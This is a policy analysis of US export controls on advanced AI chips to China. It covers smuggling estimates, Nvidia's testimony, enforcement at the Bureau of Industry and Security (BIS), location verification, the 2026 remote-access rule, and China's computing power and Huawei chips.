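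That gap alone does not prove smuggling, because trade figures from two countries rarely match and the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone can sell to China. So the analysts looked at prices. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which rose sharply in 2026 and was far above the price of most ordinary servers.

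Nanos and colleagues call these public sources "infallible", which goes too far. The method has several weaknesses:

- **Lawful AI servers:** Price does not show whether a server contains restricted chips. A server full of permitted chips, or of licensed H200s, can also be expensive.
- **The American detour:** Taiwanese-made H200s must go to the United States for testing before they go to China. Licensed sales therefore add to the overall gap between the two countries' figures.
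- **Units:** Customs forms might count a rack of 72 chips as one item, which would raise the average price.
- **Missing goods:** The statistics leave out anything that importers hide or describe as something else, so the true figure could also be higher.

Chinese importers may have less reason to hide these goods than one would expect, because the sale breaks American law, not Chinese law. That helps explain how smuggled servers could appear in official statistics.

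$11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if each server held eight. Those chips would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, depending on the model, which is about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's total. The rest must reflect earlier years, other routes or private data.

| Estimate | Period | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Mostly reported cases |
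| Financial Times | Three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion | Contracts, filings and interviews |
| Reuters' source, in Quartz | May 2025 to May 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of chips, through subsidiaries only | One person in the supply chain |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Apparently all years | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly a million chips | Shipments compared with known data centres |
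| Nanos and colleagues, trade data | 2026 | At least about $11 billion, or perhaps 220,000 chips | Import and export statistics |

The estimates cover different periods and routes, so adding them would count some chips twice. Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold about 80,000 chips to China under licence in the quarter to late October. If the true number of diverted chips is at least half the trade figure, more than that reached China through diversion in 2026.

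### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to be certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). In a prepared statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

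A Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said that by the end of that day's interview, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of one of the committees, told reporters that Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". Mast said those answers, if truthful, showed "willful blindness" (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

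That phrase matters legally because US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. Nvidia could therefore have broken the rules even if Huang did not believe that a particular customer was a smuggler, though no court has found that it did.

Nvidia's best defence is that the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the inquiry. Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Commerce investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier, according to Gioino, so Nvidia had some reason for concern. Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every letter BIS has sent since January 2025 telling a company it needs a licence. The list should help show whether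 BIS failed to use these letters, which are one of its fastest tools.

At a Senate hearing two days later, Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access among the ways around the controls, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers recently to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues treat this as a sign that Nvidia knew about the risk of chips being diverted to China. This is weak evidence, because BIS had just begun requiring licences for four countries in that region, and a cautious company would have stopped shipments anyway.

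### The people who enforce the rules

BIS is small for an agency that polices trade in everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. It had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but no long-term plan for how many people it needed, according to GAO.

The administration asked Congress for $303 million for BIS for fiscal year 2026, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported. BIS received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. BIS has asked for $450 million for 2027, including money for 290 more enforcement agents.

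*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the request covers 1,077 positions. Mondaq describes these as additional posts, but 1,077 is probably the total, because the increases BIS lists for enforcement and technical staff come to 425, which would bring the 2024 total to about 1,010.

BIS also posts export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to see whether they are genuine and whether the goods are where they should be. BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025. The 2027 request would raise the number from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

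BIS (2025) called end-use checks a "critical element" of its work, but they have limits. An officer can confirm that a server is in a Malaysian data centre, but the owner can ship it out the next day. In China, officers need the government's agreement before they can visit a company.

Enforcement already brings in more than it costs. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeited property and $5 million in restitution (Free Press Journal, *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that more agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026).

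Those totals provide little information about chip smuggling. About half the money came from one company, Cadence, which paid roughly $140 million over sales of chip-design software to a Chinese military university. Fines are easier to collect from a large American company than from a trader abroad who can close one business and open another.

The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum, about $252 million, over equipment shipped to the Chinese chip maker SMIC. David Peters, who heads BIS's enforcement arm, still considers the limits too low to deter offenders.

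For chip smuggling, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose a smuggler makes a 50% profit on each successful shipment. If investigators catch him, he loses that profit and pays a fine of twice the shipment's value. He still makes money on average if they catch fewer than one shipment in five. The risk of prison changes that calculation for people within reach of American courts, but many intermediaries are outside it.

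BIS has also given companies less help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government-led training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that penalties before this administration were "anemic" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Higher fines give honest exporters a reason to look for suspicious buyers, but exporters also need to know how to recognise them.

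### Could the chips report where they are?

Location verification would let a chip's maker or the government check its position after delivery. In the most common proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

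**Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia, but not in China, whose nearest territory is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not where it should be or that someone had tampered with it.

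This would help most with the most common problem, servers being moved from Malaysia to China after a lawful sale. BIS could send its few officers to data centres whose chips had stopped responding. A lack of response would be a better lead than most that BIS now has, though it would not prove smuggling, since an owner might have switched the chips off or put them in storage.

Location checks would not affect chips that TSMC made for Huawei, because Huawei would not build in the feature. They also would not catch a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Malaysia. Extracting a chip's secret key would be difficult, but a government might manage it and then have another machine respond to the location checks in the chip's place.

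Nvidia opposes mandatory controls inside its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. This objection is strongest against a "kill switch" that would let someone disable a chip remotely. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, though any added code can contain flaws. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can help customers check where their chips are, so the basic method is practical.

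Foreign buyers might also distrust chips that send information to an American company. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals to track chips. This distrust is less of a problem for BIS among buyers in China than among those in Malaysia or Brazil, who could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips but might come to prefer Huawei's.

The 180-day deadline would be realistic only for a system that uses the keys and software already on the chips. New security hardware would take much longer. For meters that count a chip's calculations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. He also argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because they can't expect to make tampering impossible.

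### Why the threshold is not enough

BIS's thresholds determine which chips a law-abiding company may sell without a licence, but they don't limit the performance of diverted chips. If the 220,000 chips implied by the trade data were H100s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 1.5 million H20s, more than IFP thought China had in April 2025. Even if BIS had set a threshold in 2023 that kept out every H20, diversion on this scale would still have supplied more computing speed than the threshold withheld.

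A stricter threshold can make smuggling more profitable, because buyers who can't get a weaker chip legally will pay more for a diverted one. Thresholds are still useful because smuggled chips cost more, usually come without the maker's support, and are hard to collect in the tens of thousands that a large training run needs. Smuggled chips are better suited to inference, which a company can spread over many small sites.

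Untraced chips also make it harder to choose the next threshold. When BIS decides whether to license the H200, it needs to know how much computing power China already has. If a million chips were uncounted, China's share of the world total would be higher than the 14% implied by CNAS's figures. A ceiling on China's total, such as the one Moolenaar proposed, would depend even more on an accurate count, which nobody in Washington has.

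## Can the rules reach computing power that is rented and not shipped?

Since 19 November 2026, the rules can cover some rented computing power, but only if the chips are outside the United States and the customer rents a lot of them. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country without breaking US rules.

The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there containing advanced Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s, the company could use 2,400 of them without importing any.

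### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export controls deal with the movement of goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing power over a network sends data and instructions and gets back results, but never receives the chip.

In January 2009, BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that BIS confirmed that position in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

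This position was reasonable in 2009, when cloud customers mostly rented storage and ordinary servers, and requiring a licence for every foreign login would have overwhelmed BIS with harmless cases. But it suits AI badly. A developer wants a trained model or its output, and both can be sent over the internet, so the developer loses little by using a chip that stays abroad.

BIS had slightly narrowed the gap before 2026. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in any country. In May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers might also need a licence if they knew a foreign data centre would use the chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. But an ordinary Chinese company could still rent computing power from a Malaysian or Japanese data-centre owner.

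### How long officials knew

BIS asked for ideas on remote access in October 2023. Two weeks later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making American cloud providers check their customers. The rule BIS proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. BIS had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The government would have learned who was renting computing power, but most of those customers could have kept renting it.

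Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would also let BIS control access over a network. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the bill again in mid-January 2026 "by an overwhelming majority", as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

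BIS reviewed the issue again in August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. A strong new Chinese model raises the question of which chips its developer used, and rented chips leave no customs record in China. Officials came up with a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that they might share with industry as soon as September, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

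BIS based the November rule on powers it already had under the 2018 act, so the Senate's inaction on the bill does not explain why the agency waited three years.

### The Megaspeed affair

Suspicions about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, made rented computing power a much more urgent subject. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect the company of passing Nvidia chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to such chips.

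Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal, but renting them out from a data centre in another country was generally legal under the position BIS had held since 2009. If Megaspeed only rented out its chips, it may not have broken any export rule.

Nvidia was one of Megaspeed's suppliers. The Information reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. In its defence, Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 without a formal warning.

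BIS relies on suppliers to be suspicious of their customers, which is harder for a company whose chief executive is close to one of them.

BIS announced the remote-access rule three days after Huang resigned. He was back in the job by early December, when two House committees and a Senate committee questioned him about chips reaching China.

### What the rule requires

BIS kept its controls on the movement of chips and did not declare renting an export, but it made the need for a licence depend on whom a data centre will serve.

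A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covers computing power provided to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the rules' measure of computing speed.

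Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It has no *de minimis* exemption. Under many other export rules, that exemption puts a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Without it, an exporter cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign server.

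It is easier to get permission to rent chips to a Chinese company than to sell them to it, because officials review rental applications case by case. If Alibaba wanted to fill its own data centre in Japan with Blackwell chips, officials would presume denial, but they would not if a Japanese company wanted the same chips to rent to Alibaba. BIS has applied a looser standard to much the same access, though it calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones.

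An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips among several connected data centres. If the sites share resources, balance work and copy data between them, BIS treats them as a single system and adds up their computing power.

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips, then sign one a year later. If the new customer pushes the data centre over the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

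Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". Based on that wording, operators seem to risk losing their next order of chips more than their current contracts.

Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Operators who relied on BIS's advisory opinions have good reason to object if the agency now treats those arrangements as violations.

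**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to computing for commercial recommender systems.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the data centre's customers are. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter or another party to the transfer meets the reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. That exemption applies only to the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Alibaba.

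### A data centre with one large Chinese tenant

Suppose a Japanese company owns a data centre with 40 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each rack has a TPP of about 2,880,000. The company rents ten racks to a Chinese AI developer and the rest to Japanese customers.

The Chinese tenant can use 28,800,000 TPP, 2.4 times the threshold. If the tenant signed its contract before the rule came out, the operator has until 17 February to get a licence. If the operator now orders more racks for this tenant, the supplier needs a licence to ship them. The other 30 racks do not count as long as the tenant cannot use them.

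That last condition may be hard to meet in an ordinary cloud service, where customers share a pool of chips and can use more when demand is high. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate.

The table shows how the result changes with the arrangement.

| Racks for the Chinese tenant | TPP | Licence needed for remote access? |
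|---|---|---|
| Four, at one site | 11,520,000 | No |
| Ten, at one site | 28,800,000 | Yes |
| Ten, across three linked sites | 28,800,000 in total | Yes |
| Ten, across three unlinked sites (four, three and three) | No more than 11,520,000 at any site | Probably not |
| Ten, used only for product recommendations | 28,800,000 | No |

If the data centre were in Malaysia, the supplier would need a licence for all 40 racks, even if the operator had no Chinese customers.

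A data centre with several smaller Chinese tenants is harder to classify. Suppose three unrelated companies each rent two racks. Each has 5,760,000 TPP, but together they have 17,280,000. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether to add the three companies' TPP together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding among the main points for companies to raise in their comments.

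### Does it cover running models?

BIS's summary of the rule mentions only training, but the fuller explanation refers to the "training or running" of advanced models. The control itself depends on the volume of computing power, so it covers a Chinese company that rents ten racks, whether the company uses them to train a model or to answer users' questions.

The threshold limits the two uses very differently, though. A customer can stay just below it with 757 H100s, which would need more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their top speed. Smaller runs are still possible. Going by DeepSeek's results, 757 H800s could have trained V3 in about five months.

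They could also run models for many people. At the earlier estimate of about 250 tokens a second for an H100 with its memory full, 757 H100s would generate about 189,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is enough for 1.6 million 10,000-token answers each day. Larger batches on linked chips would raise the total.

The rule also leaves out chips that are not in 3A090. A data centre with only H20s would not need a licence under this control, however many Chinese customers it had. This matters little while operators outside China can buy much better chips, but it could matter more if they start looking for hardware they can rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The H20 is better at inference than at training.

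### Splitting the work

A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten operators, or 7,570 chips in all, without any operator exceeding the threshold.

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but a customer could rent from several that have different owners and need no connection to each other. The customer's own software could send each question to whichever site was free. It is unclear whether that would make the sites "linked", and each operator might not know that the others were involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's working group warned of this problem.

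Splitting the work among operators works well for inference, and a customer using ten of them could get 16 million of those long answers a day. A large training run is harder to split because the sites would have to exchange results constantly. But developers can spread out the inference that reinforcement learning needs, then send the model's attempts to one place for training. The rule is therefore a better barrier to pretraining than to newer methods such as reinforcement learning.

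BIS could lower the threshold, but that would catch many more small customers. Adding up each customer's rentals across all operators would address the problem directly, but BIS would need operators to report what each Chinese company rents, since no single operator can calculate the total.

### What operators know about their customers

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", so BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers thoroughly, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

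Identifying who uses the chips is fairly easy when the customer is Alibaba, but much harder when a newly formed Singapore company rents the racks and resells computing time to others. The rule covers indirect access, so using an intermediary does not make the arrangement legal. But the operator may see only the intermediary, and the company that supplied the chips is one step further from the users.

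To use the exemption for recommender systems, operators have to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is. Some recommender systems now use the same kind of neural network as language models, and a company can switch a chip from one job to the other within minutes. An operator could ask for a written promise and watch for changes in power use or network traffic. Reading the customer's programs and data would be more reliable, but most customers would refuse.

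A large internet company could rent ten racks to run recommendations and use them at night to generate training data. BIS could exempt only systems that run separately from the customer's other work, but separate hardware could still do both jobs.

### Data centres inside the United States

BIS says the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but in the same document it describes them as "overseas". The rule requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Installing a chip in Texas is none of these, and neither is renting it to a Chinese company that logs in from Shanghai, at least under BIS's long-standing position.

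The rule therefore does not seem to cover American data centres. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, but do not say how many have done so.

Oddly, a Chinese developer's Japanese provider might need a licence to rent it ten racks in Osaka, while the developer could rent the same ten racks in Dallas without one. Dallas is less worrying in some ways, because American officials can inspect the building, a court can order the operator to hand over records, and moving the chips to China would be an illegal export. But the customer could still download a model it had trained there.

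The Remote Access Security Act could extend the rules to rented computing power, because it would let BIS regulate remote access to chips even when no chip is exported. The customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024 would also have helped, since they applied to American cloud providers.

### First reactions

*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

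Other companies reacted by stopping business that the rule might still allow. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Super Micro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

These reports are second-hand and cover only roughly the first two weeks, but they suggest that the rule may have more effect than its wording requires. An operator can apply for a licence, and officials are not supposed to presume refusal. But a bank lending money for a data centre has no past decisions from which to judge the odds of approval. If BIS approves most of the early applications, some of this business may return.

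The rule puts host countries' own companies at a disadvantage. A Malaysian operator has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, even to serve Malaysian hospitals, while an American competitor in the same city can receive the chips without one. Host governments may also have to police renting if they want to avoid the penalties BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for sending American AI chips on to other countries, but this requirement does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside Malaysia.

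China's government had wanted Chinese companies to keep most of their licensed H200s in data centres outside the mainland, which would let them use American chips while Chinese suppliers kept more of the market at home. The new licence requirement makes that harder for companies that rent computing power.

It also gives the two governments something else to bargain over when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule runs out in January.

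## Have the controls held back Chinese AI in spite of the delays?

The controls have probably deprived China of a lot of computing power but have affected its best models much less. In late 2026 the United States had roughly six to nine times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei's newest chip was about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Yet China's leading models were only months behind America's.

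### China's computing power

Researchers usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", which are based on computing speed and ignore memory bandwidth. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although it is good at inference.

Epoch AI has studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centre sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure each building's cooling equipment, which indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Water vapour and moving fans showed which buildings were running. The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened.

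They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

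China could still have many sites of that size, but Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Their finding is hard to reconcile with *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026), which reported in July that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a far larger site using only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full one-gigawatt site would hold about 476,000 H100-equivalents. But Z.ai had switched on only part of the site, so much of it was probably still empty.

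For the whole country, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every channel through which Chinese companies get chips:

| Channel | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
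| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That total is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and every Chinese chip maker except Huawei. With the same omissions, ChinaTalk's figures give just under 6%, so the two estimates largely agree. (Bogaart and colleagues' figure of about 10%, also from Epoch AI, is harder to reconcile with either.)

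According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American cloud providers hold about 16 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly six times China's total, or about nine times excluding what China uses remotely. Other published ratios are similar. Dan Wang gives about seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine.

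In September, the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan put China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%, a much narrower gap (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu was speaking of computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is less reassuring than it looks because his total depends on the share of chips he assumed were in use. He calculated that the work needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips were in use at any moment. Assuming 30% would have given a total of 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million.

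Corvino's conversion from tokens to chips is also questionable. Li also reports a forecast from China Telecom's research institute that China will process 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026. At the rate Corvino used for business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, this would take 14 million H100s running all year. Processing requests in large batches can raise a chip's output many times over, so his rate is probably too low for much of this work.

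### The gap between models

Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Brookings puts the lead at "several months or more", with American models ahead in mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks for agents. Both are informed judgements without supporting calculations.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in 2026 that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles such figures. The earlier figure is a range, which suggests it covers several tests, so the two may not be comparable. A gap in points also can't be converted into months. When most good models score well on a test, even a large difference in ability may look small.

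Individual releases also suggest that the gap is narrow. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, independent evaluators placed it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. Such rankings compare only released models, and American companies may be using better ones internally.

A country with relatively few chips can still have good models, because one successful training run, such as DeepSeek's for V3, needs only a small part of them. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and by training on American models' answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, wants the government to disrupt distillation.

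The chip shortage affects how many experiments China can run and how many users it can serve more than it affects the quality of its best models. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, because it can run more AI systems as researchers and workers. If Parrack is right, a gap of a few months between the two countries' best models understates the American lead.

Chinese companies have given conflicting accounts of the shortage. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that in August 2025 an executive at the company claimed Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. Huawei sells those chips, so it has an interest in making that claim. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations about overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

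Companies' actions are better evidence. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, which delayed the model. The price of H200 servers in mainland China tripled in a year, which probably wouldn't have happened if buyers had enough good chips.

### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 figure is four times the upper limit that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS estimated that June. Many of Huawei's chips contained processors from TSMC, and Kessler may have been counting only chips made entirely in China.

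Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, saying that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That seems exaggerated, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

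Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower at 8-bit calculations than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, while Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100. The 910C has two dies (pieces of processor silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of the dies used in these chips. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, probably because larger dies from SMIC would have too many defects. The drop in speed is some of the clearest evidence that the controls on manufacturing have worked.

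Memory limits the number of chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls to run out in 2026. Chinese factories will supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year. Half of the 1.5 million chips will be a version called the 950PR, which uses slower memory and is designed for processing prompts.

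The other version, the 950DT, has memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, which makes it better suited to generating answers. Epoch AI assumes it will cost $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei is therefore more competitive in inference than in training, as long as it can get enough memory.

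DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them, TechNode (2026) reported in September. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, including those with smuggled memory. In December, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. The Inner Mongolia site may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

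Huawei now has more customers for its AI chips than it can supply. In September it put off selling them abroad because of demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, but China would probably still have had fewer chips than the United States. Brookings attributes the chip shortage at Chinese laboratories to a lack of capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

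Comparing companies within China doesn't help much either, because outsiders don't know which of them use smuggled or rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's computing power. Estimates of rented American capacity range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper figure is three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China has.

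Timing is another problem, because BIS tightened and loosened the rules several times, and chips bought under one rule stay in use for years under the next. The stockpile delayed the full effect of the December 2024 HBM controls until now. Since 2025 Beijing has also kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license, so American policy is not the only cause of the current shortage.

### Three readings of the evidence

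Supporters say the controls work despite leaks. Huawei's memory shortage, its smaller processors and the high price of H200s fit this view. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models fits less well, unless smuggled and rented chips explain it. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because supporters can credit the controls for any Chinese weakness and attribute any strength to leaks.

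Others think the controls slowed China but also sped up its self-reliance. By July 2026, Chinese chips made up more than half of China's AI chip market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). In the first half of the year, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up 86% from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Few of Nvidia's H200s had arrived by then, so most of its shipments were probably weaker chips.

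Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Each developer that switches also helps Huawei find and fix problems in its software. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* notes that Chinese buyers increasingly have to use local chips, so the controls are not the only reason for the switch. Huawei has also hardly been self-reliant, since much of its growth so far has depended on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

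The third reading is that the controls did little except cost American companies sales. The evidence for it is the narrow gap between American and Chinese models and Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. Jensen Huang has called the move to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America. But Huawei is struggling to get memory and Chinese companies are paying smugglers, which would not be happening if the controls had done so little.

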